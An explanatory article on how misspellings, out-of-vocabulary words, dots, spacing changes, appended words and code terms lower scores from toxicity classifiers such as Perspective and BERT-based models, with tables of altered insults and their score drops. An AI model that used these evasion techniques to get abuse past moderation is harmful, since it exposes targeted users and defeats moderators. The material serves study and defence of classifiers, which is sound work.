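# Misspelled and out-of-vocabulary words as a way around toxicity scoring systems

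## Toxicity scores, vocabularies and unknown words

A toxicity scoring system is software that gives text a number, the toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. Websites use these scores to choose comments for moderators to review, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections of text too large for people to read. The software learns from comments that people have rated, and much of what it learns is tied to particular words. If someone spells an insult in a way that people can still read but that did not appear in those comments, the score may fall sharply, sometimes to the level of a harmless remark.

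Much of the research on this weakness concerns one service, Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google's parent company Alphabet, launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. It had built the system with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team as part of a research project called Conversation AI. Perspective was an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. A website sent a comment to Google's servers and got a score back. Jigsaw also opened a public demonstration page where anyone could type a phrase and see its score. One day after the launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested the system using only that page. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* showed that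 misspelled insults could score far lower than the same insults spelled correctly.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how Jigsaw built and ran the service, traces the project to a meeting between the Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. That origin probably explains why the definition of toxicity is based on people being driven out of conversations. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ..."

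Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments instead of writing rules for spotting toxic ones. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. The instructions that Rieder and Skop found were somewhat looser than the public definition, since a worker could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it seemed unlikely to drive anyone away. By the launch, Jigsaw had hundreds of thousands of rated comments, and it trained a model to give high scores to new comments that resembled those marked as toxic.

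The first organisations to test Perspective were The New York Times, Wikipedia, The Economist and The Guardian. The Times had the clearest need because its staff reviewed every comment, and in 2016 it could open only about 10 percent of its articles to comments. In June 2017 it introduced Moderator, a system that ran on Jigsaw's technology, as Roberts (2017) reported for *Fortune*. By May 2018 the number of articles open to comments had tripled, according to *New York Times*, a post on Google's own blog (Adams, 2018). Wikipedia was interested in research on how editors treat each other. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists 100,000 Wikipedia comments, with ten human judgments each on whether they were personal attacks, and machine-made labels for about 95 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw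 (2021).

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, found a use for Perspective that nobody had planned for in 2017. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, an interview from June 2023, Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective. Developers fed a model half-finished sentences likely to provoke abuse, sent its completions to Perspective and counted how many scored as toxic. They could also score a model's training text beforehand and remove the most toxic parts. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 research papers by how they used Perspective and found 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that filtered training text. An insult that Perspective missed went uncounted in the evaluation or stayed in the training text.

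Jigsaw has since decided to close Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set 31 December 2026 as the last day of operation and February 2026 as the end of new requests for access. Jigsaw offered no help with moving to another tool, and said it was closing the service because AI had advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity service had fallen. Any published Perspective score applies only to the date on which someone obtained it, especially because Jigsaw sometimes changed the models without announcing it.

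### What a score means and what a threshold does

Perspective's scores ran from 0 to 1, which the demonstration page showed as a percentage. According to the documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The score therefore estimates how many readers would find a comment toxic, and is a poor measure of how bad the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a cruel remark that half of its readers miss.

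Hartmann and colleagues dispute even that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, unlike real comment sections, and they argue that the result matches neither the share of toxic comments on a site nor the share of people who would object. This seems right as a warning against taking 0.8 to mean that 80% of people would object. It matters less for experiments on spelling, which compare two versions of the same sentence on the same system, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 is still informative even if neither figure is a true probability.

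What happens to a comment depends on the threshold, the score above which a site flags, holds or removes a text. Each site picked its own. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a manual page for commenting software that news sites used, sets out a typical arrangement with a default threshold of 0.8:

- A commenter whose text scores above 0.8 gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it.
- If the new version scores below 0.8, the software publishes it.
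- If it still scores above 0.8, the software hides it and places it in a queue, where a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

A lower threshold catches more abuse but also holds up more harmless comments, so the right balance depends on the site and how many moderators it can pay. Getting an insult published is easier than it might sound, because the altered comment only has to score 0.79, just below the threshold. Jigsaw hoped the warning would lead people to write something more civil, but it also shows a determined commenter that the first attempt failed.

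On its project page, Conversation AI advised against using Perspective for automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and acknowledged that they would miss patterns of toxicity that were absent from their training data. Jigsaw recommended the scores as an aid to human moderators, who would notice an oddly spelled insult if it reached them. Whether it does depends on how the site uses the score. If moderators start with the highest-scoring comments, they may never get to an insult whose spelling has lowered its score.

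### Word lists and learned classifiers

The simplest automatic moderation flags every comment that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. Such a list is cheap and easy to inspect, but this method ignores how a word is used and misses any spelling that is not on the list.

Perspective used a learned classifier instead of a keyword list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's many numerical weights until its scores come close to the labels that people gave. Those weights then determine the score of any new text. Before the launch, Jigsaw's president Jared Cohen claimed that this approach was far more accurate than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016).

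Sample comments from the demonstration page partly support him. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) reprinted comments about climate change that Perspective had sorted into high, middling and low toxicity. The word "stupid" appears in a comment in each group, and a word list would have flagged all three comments or none. The one in the high group calls other people stupid, the one in the middle group tells people to stop being stupid and ignorant, and the one in the low group says "I believe they think I am stupid."

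But a classifier can still rely heavily on individual words. In *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, the journalist Roberts (2017) describes trying the tool on launch day with a sarcastic phrase that included a fairly new political slur. It scored 4%. A harmless saying containing a swear word scored very high. Rieder and Skop describe the models as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words or combinations of words add to the score. Lexical filtering is moderation that depends on recognising particular words, so the term covers both a plain word list and a classifier that behaves this way.

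### Four ways of taking in text

A classifier works on numbers, so software must first convert the text into numbers. The conversion method determines how much of an unfamiliar spelling reaches the classifier. For example, the last word of "You are an idiot" could be changed to "idiiot", one of the misspellings that Hosseini and colleagues printed. Four common methods turn the misspelled word into quite different input.

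| Method | "idiot" becomes | "idiiot" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | the entry for "idiot" | the unknown token |
| Subword tokens | idiot | id + ii + ot (one possible split) |
| Character n-grams, with n = 3 | idi, dio, iot | idi, dii, iio, iot |
| Bytes | 105 100 105 111 116 | 105 100 105 105 111 116 |

A classifier that works with whole words has a vocabulary, a fixed set of words for which it has learned a representation. Any word or spelling missing from that set is an out-of-vocabulary word, and the software replaces every such word with the same placeholder, the unknown token. "You are an idiiot" and "You are an engineeer" therefore become the same input, and no later processing can tell them apart.

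Perspective began with methods of this family. Early work used a "bag of words", which records the words in a comment and ignores their order. A later version used GloVe, an algorithm that represents each word as a long row of numbers. It learns these numbers from large collections of text, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. This helps a classifier that has learned about "stupid" recognize "foolish", but it does not help with a spelling that has no row of its own.

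An unknown word can also raise or lower a toxicity score, because the placeholder that stands for it has a learned representation like any other vocabulary entry. A critic writes in the AI Incident Database that some names, including "DeShawn", received higher toxicity scores than names typical of white Americans, and that the Perspective team attributed this to the system's handling of out-of-vocabulary words. The account is second-hand and hostile, but the explanation is plausible.

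**Subword tokens.** A subword vocabulary holds frequent words and frequent fragments of words. A common word such as "idiot" may have its own entry, while a rare word is split into several fragments. Almost no word is strictly out of vocabulary, because the fragments go down to single letters or close to it. But a misspelled insult can still be hard to recognize. The fragments of "idiiot" may have nothing to do with the entry for "idiot", and the classifier has probably seen few insults with those fragments in that order.

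**Character n-grams.** A character n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring characters, which the classifier uses as a feature. With runs of three, "idiot" yields "idi", "dio" and "iot", and the first and last of these survive in "idiiot". The surviving runs can therefore still contribute to the toxicity score. How much they contribute depends on whether they are typical of insults or also common in ordinary words ("iot" is also in "patriot" and "riot").

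Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take two or more. A byte-level model takes these bytes directly as input and has no word vocabulary, so no spelling can be out of vocabulary. In the example, the only change is one more 105, the byte for "i". The model still has to learn from its training data that the two sequences mean the same thing to a reader, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will. Jigsaw later moved Perspective to a byte-level model called Charformer.

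### Testing a classifier from outside

Most experiments on altered spellings assume black-box access, meaning that the tester can submit texts and see the scores but cannot see the model or its training data. Anyone with a browser had this access through Perspective's demonstration page. The tester can measure how much a misspelling lowered a score but has to infer the reason.

Researchers usually report how well a classifier does over a whole collection of labelled comments, and two measures recur. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts that the classifier finds (recall, *R*) with the share of its flags that are right (precision, *P*):

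F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a collection contains 100 toxic comments, and a classifier flags 80 comments, of which 60 are toxic. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. If respelling then makes the classifier miss 30 of those 60 toxic comments, while it still flags the 20 non-toxic ones, recall drops to 0.3, precision to 0.6 and F1 to 0.4. An F1 score applies to a particular threshold, since changing the threshold changes which comments the classifier flags.

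AUC-ROC does not require that choice. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly picked toxic text higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. But a classifier with a high AUC-ROC can still fail in practice. If respelling lowers the score of every toxic comment from 0.9 to 0.5 while harmless ones stay at 0.1, AUC-ROC stays at 1, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 no longer catches any toxic comments.

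## What counts as an out-of-vocabulary substitution

An out-of-vocabulary substitution replaces a word in the classifier's vocabulary with a spelling that is outside it but that readers still understand. The name comes from *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), a paper about fooling text classifiers. Li and colleagues grouped several earlier experiments that had replaced a word with "one legible but out-of-vocabulary word", including the 2017 test of Perspective by Hosseini and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues had written only of misspellings and added punctuation. They counted an altered phrase as a success if it kept the abusive language of the original and scored significantly lower.

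Put together, the two descriptions give three conditions:

- The classifier has no entry for the new spelling.
- The intended reader recovers the original word.
- The toxicity score falls.

### When a condition fails

Changing "You are an idiot" to "You are silly" to get past a classifier is not an out-of-vocabulary substitution, because "silly" is in the vocabulary and the classifier scores the word the writer used. The score will probably fall, but the lower score may be right, since the insult is milder.

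An unknown spelling is easy to produce. Li and colleagues point out that there are about 26<sup>*n*</sup> possible strings of *n* letters, which comes to nearly 12 million for five-letter strings alone. A classifier's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, according to *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). Almost any change to a word therefore takes it out of the vocabulary, and the writer's main constraint is keeping the word recognizable to readers.

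An altered word counts as a substitution only if the intended reader can still recognize the original. Replacing "idiot" with five random letters may well lower the score, but no reader receives the insult. The substitution also fails if readers take the altered word for a different one, as Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) noted in *All You Need is "Love"* when they designed misspellings to test seven hate speech classifiers. The condition specifies the *intended* reader because regulars on a forum may immediately understand a spelling that puzzles a newcomer or a moderator.

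A legible spelling can also be missing from the classifier's vocabulary and still leave the score high, which makes it a failed attempt at evasion. A spelling that once worked can fail later. "Idiiot" lowered one phrase's toxicity score to 20% in 2017, but the same phrase scored 94% when Gröndahl and colleagues entered it again for their 2018 paper. So whether a spelling counts depends on the classifier, the date and the audience.

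It is less clear how far the score must fall, since "significantly lower" is not an exact amount. It seems best to report both scores and let each site apply its own threshold.

The vocabulary condition is the hardest to check because a tester with black-box access cannot look up whether a spelling is in the classifier's vocabulary. For classifiers that work with subword tokens or bytes, the condition is a matter of degree that depends on how well the classifier has learned to connect the new spelling with the original word.

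### The 2017 demonstration

Hosseini and colleagues took nine of the sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election from Perspective's demonstration page. The comments had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. The researchers altered the insulting words by hand and typed the phrases back in to get new scores.

| Altered phrase | Kind of change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
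| "[...] If you think differently you're an idiiot." | doubled letter | 84% | 20% |
| "They're st.upid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | dot | 86% | 2% |
| "They are liberal i.diots who are un.educated" | dots | 90% | 15% |
| "idiiots. backward thinking people. nationaalists. not accepting facts. susceptible to l.ies." | doubled letters and a dot | 80% | 17% |
| "They are st.upid and ig.norant with no class" | dots | 91% | 11% |
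| "It's stuipd and wrong" | swapped letters | 89% | 17% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are id.iots" | dot | 90% | 12% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a mo.ron" | dot | 80% | 13% |
| "S c r e w you trump supporters" | spaces between all letters | 79% | 17% |

The average score fell from 85% to 14%, and no altered phrase scored above 20%, which was about the level of the harmless samples. Three of the originals scored only 79% or 80%, so a site with a threshold of 80% might have let them through anyway. The other six were clear cases, and a small change to one or two words brought each of them far below any threshold a site would plausibly choose. Much of the hostility remained in ordinary spelling, including "with no class" and "backward thinking people", but it did little to keep the scores up.

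Dots appear in six of the nine phrases, including the one whose toxicity score fell the most, but these examples don't show whether dots are the most effective change. Hosseini and colleagues varied the words and the kinds of error for illustration, and did not try each kind on the same word.

They also did not ask anyone to read the altered phrases, though there is little doubt that people can. A mistake in the press coverage is a small piece of evidence for this. Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) printed the altered words as "iidiot" and "stu.pid", neither of which is in the paper. The writer evidently recognised the words but did not remember exactly where the extra characters were.

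### Whether a change carries over to other phrases

Hosseini and colleagues reported that if altering a word in a certain way lowered the score of one phrase, the same alteration was likely to lower the score of another phrase containing that word. The University of Washington, where they worked, highlighted this in its announcement because it meant someone could compile a "dictionary" of altered words and reuse it.

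When a substitution transfers between comments, one person can find it by trial and error and others can reuse it whenever they use the word, even if they have never seen a toxicity score. Without transfer, commenters would have to experiment again with every comment. Transfer also helps moderators to some extent, because a site can notice and collect spellings that many people reuse.

The evidence for transfer is thin. Hosseini and colleagues reported observing it but did not say how many phrases they tried. Their table contains two repeated alterations. "St.upid" appears in phrases that scored 2% and 11%, and "idiiot" (once in the plural) in phrases that scored 20% and 17%. These scores are consistent with transfer but are a weak test of it, because for each alteration, one of the two phrases also contains other altered words. Still, one would expect transfer from a classifier that gives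 a word the same representation wherever it occurs.

### What nine phrases can establish

The scores fell so far that nine examples are enough to show that misspelling an insult *could* defeat Perspective in February 2017. The table lists only successes, so it can't be used to calculate how often a misspelling would work. Hosseini and colleagues describe a writer who keeps trying alterations until one works, but they do not report how many attempts failed. Some must have failed, because they also found Perspective "somewhat robust" to insults with random changes.

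A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), makes a related complaint, that the 2017 work had no calculated approach. Li and colleagues did have one, a program that finds the words that contribute most to a score, generates five altered versions of each and keeps whichever lowers the score most. This is a better way to find out how badly a classifier can fail, but what an angry commenter would do is probably closer to the hand-made version.

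The 2017 table also has no control phrases. One useful control would have been the same sentence with the insult deleted. If "It's and wrong" had also scored 17%, the altered word would have added about as much to the score as no word. Another would have been a phrase with its insult intact and a harmless word misspelled. If its score had dropped too, the unfamiliar spelling would have lowered the score. Hosseini and colleagues found that most misspelled and random words scored 34%, but that figure alone is not enough to determine which of these was happening.

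### Other ways of lowering a score

Altered spellings are one kind of "algospeak". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as language written so that its intended audience can still understand it but automatic systems are less likely to detect it. This definition requires legibility and a lower score, but it doesn't require the word to be missing from the scoring system's vocabulary, so it includes many things that are not out-of-vocabulary substitutions.

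For the word "foolish", Li and colleagues list both the misspelling "folish" and the ordinary synonym "silly". Their program can choose either kind of change, so its overall success rate doesn't measure misspelling alone. The two kinds of change also carry different risks. Some methods of representing words place "worst" and "better" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so a program that picks replacements by closeness can reverse the meaning of a text, which Li and colleagues had to guard against. The main risk with a misspelling is that the reader won't recognise the word.

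Someone can also leave the insult unchanged and add friendly words after it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, tested this on a short hostile message. One classifier built on the language model BERT scored the message 0.951 by itself and 0.303 with nine positive words added. This can work even if every word is in the vocabulary, because the classifier scores the text as a whole and the added words lower the score. Perspective's score fell only from 0.899 with one added word to 0.853 with sixteen, still above a threshold of 0.8. Berezin and colleagues nonetheless call Perspective vulnerable, which seems to overstate the attack's effect.

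Coded terms are ordinary words to which a group has given a second meaning. In September 2016, users of the forum 4chan proposed "Operation Google", in which people would refer to ethnic groups by the names of technology companies and products. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, describe it as partly an attempt to avoid systems such as Google's Conversation AI. A classifier already has "Google" in its vocabulary and has learned that the word is harmless, so the coded term does not meet the vocabulary condition. Readers also have to learn the code, whereas they can understand a misspelled insult without explanation, which is perhaps one reason the code did not catch on more widely. According to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 4chan, "google" appeared on the forum's politics board at more than five times its normal rate on 22 September,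 and the burst had died down by 26 September.

Fillies and colleagues compared code words to unknown spellings. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, altered up to five words in each, and asked language models to identify the misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the altered words. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the statements when code words replaced the four most important words, but it detected over 80% of those with unknown spellings even at the highest level of alteration. It recovered the original word from a single code word only 40% of the time, but recovered most of the words with unknown spellings at every level. The study tested misinformation rather than insults and had no human readers, so these figures don't show how well people understand the altered words. They are still a good reason to count code words and unknown spellings separately.

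Respellings may also be a fairly small share of the methods people use. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), counted the methods in toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.49% of the passages, and substitutions based on similar sound or appearance for 5.03%. Chinese writers usually make sound-alike substitutions with existing characters, so some of the substitutions in that 5.03% may be known words. The figures describe one set of communities in one language, and English-language comment sections could be quite different.

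Invisible characters fit the definition less neatly. Text can contain characters that take up no space on the screen or that tell software to delete or reorder the characters next to them. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used these, along with letters that look identical to others, to disrupt commercial and open-source language systems without any change a person could see. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on deceiving fact-checking systems, explains that the characters are missing from a model's dictionary, so the affected words become the unknown token or the wrong subword tokens. An insult altered this way could satisfy all three conditions, but the reader sees the standard spelling and has nothing to recover. Invisible characters are worth separating from visible misspellings because the remedies differ. Software can often strip out invisible characters by rule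 and restore the exact original, whereas with "folish" it has to guess which word the writer meant.

Removing spaces leaves every letter of every word in place, and Gröndahl and colleagues treat it as a change to word boundaries. If someone runs a whole comment together, a classifier that works with whole words receives a single unknown token and loses the harmless words along with the insult. Readers can still separate the words with some effort. Hosseini and colleagues' "S c r e w" is a borderline case. The extra spaces change the boundaries, but they break up only one word, and the reader can recover it, so it makes sense to count it as a substitution, even though single letters such as "s" may well be in the classifier's vocabulary.

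Dots raise a similar problem. Many classifiers, including all seven that Gröndahl and colleagues tested, remove punctuation before they process the words. If the software deletes the dot, "st.upid" becomes "stupid", which is still in the vocabulary. If it replaces the dot with a space, the result is "st upid". The vocabulary condition therefore has to apply to the cleaned text, and an outside tester may not know how the software cleans it.

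### Hard cases

An accidental typo can meet all three conditions. A fast typist might produce "stuipd" by accident, and Li and colleagues note that swapped letters are common in quick typing. In the reviews and comments they showed to human readers, 34.5% of the errors were already in the originals and the rest were planted. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, observe that any misspelling a program generates could also occur naturally.

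A typo should probably count as an out-of-vocabulary substitution, because the classifier receives the same characters whatever the writer intended. It is not evasion, which means changing the text to get it past the classifier. A site usually cannot tell a typo from evasion based on a single comment. Deliberate misspellings are not always evasive either. Sperduti and Moreo mention people who stretch out "wow" for emphasis, and someone might stretch out an insult for the same reason.

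Some misspellings happen to be other words. One of Jigsaw's own sample phrases, which scored 90%, misspelled Hillary Clinton's first name as "Hilary". That is a common name, so it is probably in a classifier's vocabulary and doesn't count as an out-of-vocabulary substitution. Inserting a space can also produce known words. "Carpet" becomes "car pet", for example, so Li and colleagues inserted spaces only into words of fewer than six letters. Fillies and colleagues treat respellings that produce a known word as a separate strategy from those that produce an unknown one. In their tests, the known words eventually got most statements past GPT-4o-mini, but the unknown spellings did not.

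A word is out of vocabulary if the classifier has no entry for it, even if dictionaries list it. "Thru" began as a respelling of "through" and is now in dictionaries, but it would be out of vocabulary for a classifier trained on formal text in which it never occurred. The same can happen with standard spellings. Sperduti and Moreo give "labor" and "labour" as a pair with no single correct form, and a classifier trained only on American text might lack the British one. Once readers know a slang spelling of an insult as a word in its own right and no longer connect it with the older word, it is a new insult rather than a substitution, even if the classifier has no entry for it. The *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* study found about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic terms that were missing from standard word lists, and many of these may be new insults of this kind.

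A misspelling that was already in the training data will often fail the vocabulary condition. Gröndahl and colleagues note that a word-based classifier cannot recognise spellings that use numbers in place of letters unless they also occur in its training set. But developers commonly leave very rare words out of a vocabulary, so a misspelling that occurred once among hundreds of thousands of training comments may still become the unknown token. A misspelling that has an entry can also score low if it appeared mostly in comments that raters found harmless. This is a different fault from having no entry, because the classifier has learned the wrong thing about the spelling.

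New training data can bring an out-of-vocabulary spelling into a system's vocabulary. Perspective's project manager, CJ Adams, told Engadget in 2017 that users could submit corrections like those in the paper to improve the system. A year later, "idiiot" scored much higher. Outsiders can't tell whether Jigsaw had added that spelling to the training data or changed how the model processes input text.

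## Why an unfamiliar spelling lowers the score

When a misspelled insult reaches a whole-word classifier as the unknown token, the classifier can only apply what it has learned about that token. A made-up classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much this can change the score.

### A toy model

This toy model is an illustration and does not describe any real service. It holds a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a comment, together with a fixed number called the bias, which sets the score of a comment with no informative words. The logistic function then turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

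score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The bias is −2. "Idiot" has a weight of +4, the unknown token has +0.1 and every other word has 0.

| Comment | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| "You are an idiiot" | −2 + 0.1 = −1.9 | 0.13 |
| "You are an engineer" | −2 | 0.12 |

A site with a threshold of 0.8 would catch only the first comment. The misspelled insult scores about the same as the remark about an engineer, because the misspelling takes 4 points off the total and adds 0.1.

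How far the score falls depends on how much the altered word contributed to it. If the writer misspells "are" but not "idiot", the toy score goes from 0.88 to 0.89. *Adv-BERT* (2020) found a similar contrast in a real classifier, a version of BERT that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.0% with a typo in the word that most influenced the output, to about 86% with a typo in a random word, and to 91.7% with a typo in the least influential word.

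A neural network can also use word order and combinations of words, so its output is not a plain sum. Even so, the toy model may be closer to real classifiers than this difference suggests. Gröndahl and colleagues compared simple classifiers with neural networks on four datasets and found that the two types did about equally well when trained on the same data. They took this as a sign that even the networks had learned features similar to short runs of words or characters.

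### The weight of the unknown token

Developers could treat unknown words as suspicious, but this would also raise the scores of harmless sentences with rare names. If the developers of the toy model raise the unknown token's weight from +0.1 to +2, "You are an idiiot" has a total of 0 and scores 0.50, which is still below the threshold. "Thank you, Eilidh" also scores 0.50 if the vocabulary lacks "Eilidh". A harmless sentence with two such names scores 0.88, the same as the correctly spelled insult. The complaint in the AI Incident Database about names such as "DeShawn" describes an error of this kind.

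Developers normally leave this weight to the training process, which sets it according to the comments that unknown words appear in. In naive Bayes, a simpler kind of classifier, the weight of a word is roughly the natural logarithm of this ratio:

share of toxic comments that contain the word / share of harmless comments that contain it

The weights in a logistic model loosely follow the same pattern. Under this approximation, a weight of +4 means that a word is about 55 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and a weight of +0.1 means that it is only 1.1 times as common. Unknown words include surnames, village names, technical terms, foreign words and ordinary typos, and most have nothing to do with abuse. A weight near zero is therefore expected, and it is right for most unknown words but wrong for the few that are altered insults.

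The weight can also be negative, as Gröndahl and colleagues found when they gave five hate speech classifiers a set of offensive tweets that raters had not judged hateful. Four of the classifiers put only 23% to 40% of these tweets in the non-hateful class, while the fifth put 89% there. The fifth was trained on just 2,435 tweets, so its vocabulary was small, and on average more than 40% of the words in each offensive tweet reached it as the unknown token. Its apparent success came from associating that token with the non-hateful class.

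In the toy model, a weight of −0.5 for the unknown token would have a similar effect. Eight unknown words would cancel out a correctly spelled "idiot" and lower the score to 0.12. It is unclear why this classifier's token became associated with harmless tweets. One possible reason is that the hateful tweets in its training data, which targeted refugees and Muslims, used a narrower range of words than the ordinary ones.

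### What survives in a run of characters

A classifier that uses character n-grams still receives part of a misspelled word. If an underscore marks the beginning and end of a word, "idiot" has five trigrams (runs of three characters):

- "idiot": _id, idi, dio, iot, ot_
- "idiiot": _id, idi, dii, iio, iot, ot_

Only "dio" has gone, so "idiiot" keeps four of the five. "Stuipd" does much worse:

- "stupid": _st, stu, tup, upi, pid, id_
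- "stuipd": _st, stu, tui, uip, ipd, pd_

It keeps two of the six. Adding a letter breaks only the trigrams that span the insertion point, and because the extra letter in "idiiot" copies its neighbour, one of those trigrams forms again. Swapping two letters changes every trigram that contains either of them.

Suppose a character-based version of the toy model divides the 4 points for an insult equally among its trigrams and gives unfamiliar trigrams no points. "You are an idiiot" then keeps 3.2 of the 4 points and scores 0.77. A comment with "stuipd" keeps 1.3 points and scores about a third. Both scores are well above the 0.13 from the whole-word version, but still below a threshold of 0.8.

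A real classifier would weight the pieces unequally. "_st" and "stu" also begin "student" and "study", so they would probably carry little weight, and "stuipd" would score lower than in the toy calculation. Longer runs of characters are more distinctive, but a misspelling breaks more of them.

| Length of run | Runs of "idiot" kept in "idiiot" | Runs of "stupid" kept in "stuipd" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
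| 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Classifiers often use several lengths together, which gives them some of the distinctiveness of long runs and some of the resilience of short ones.

### Seven classifiers and six alterations

Gröndahl and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers. Two used character n-grams of one to five characters and had learned from Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The other five worked with words and had learned from three collections of tweets. A program then altered the hateful texts in each test set in six ways:

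- It swapped two letters inside words of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place.
- It replaced some letters with numbers.
- It inserted a space into each word, apart from function words such as "the".
- It removed all the spaces.
- It added 10 to 50 common English words at the end.
- It added 10 to 50 words that were common in the non-hateful training texts.

The table gives the F1 score on the hateful class. The harmless texts stayed the same, so a fall in F1 comes from hateful texts the classifier no longer caught. CNN+GRU, LSTM and the multilayer perceptron are neural networks. Logistic regression works like the toy model.

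| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Numbers | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
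| Word CNN+GRU, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Word LSTM, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Word logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

With typos, the word-based network trained on collection C fell from 0.69 to 0.23, while character-based logistic regression fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Removing the spaces took every word-based classifier to zero or almost zero. The toy model predicts this, since each comment became a single unknown token and they all got the same score. All five classifiers evidently put that token in a non-hateful class, so they found almost none of the hateful texts.

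The character-based classifiers kept an F1 of about 0.55 when the spaces were removed and did no worse when the program inserted spaces. The number of surviving trigrams doesn't explain this difference, because "idiot" in the middle of a sentence keeps three of its five trigrams whether it is split into "id iot" or joined to the words on either side. The researchers suggest that the character runs at the beginnings and ends of words especially help classification, and removing the spaces destroys all of these runs.

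Adding words made both kinds of classifier perform worse. If ordinary words had a weight of −0.1 instead of 0 in the toy model, adding thirty of them would lower the score of "You are an idiot" from 0.88 to below 0.27.

Some of the difference between the character-based and word-based classifiers could come from their training data, though. The two character-based classifiers learned from about 116,000 Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, whereas the tweets averaged 20 words and the smallest collection held 2,435 of them. Training data clearly made a difference within a single design, since the CNN+GRU network scored 0.43 with inserted spaces after learning from collection B and only 0.08 after learning from collection C.

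Character-based and word-based classifiers are also closer in how well they handle typos than the headline figures suggest. With typos, the two character-based classifiers kept 80% and 73% of their original F1, while the word-based ones kept between 33% and 72%. The word-based classifier that kept 72% had a poor F1 to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. Still, removing spaces affected the two kinds so differently that differences in training data are unlikely to explain the results. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried a spell-checker and training on altered texts, and each recovered some of the loss from typos.

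### When the writer can search for the worst misspelling

In that experiment, a program made one random swap in a word and kept it regardless of how it affected the score. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) got a different result in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, where they had a program search for the most damaging edit. Their classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the program tried every permitted change to a single letter inside a word until the label flipped.

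The classifiers that received more information about spelling were easier to defeat. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a network that worked with whole words, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a similar network that worked with characters, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses subword tokens.

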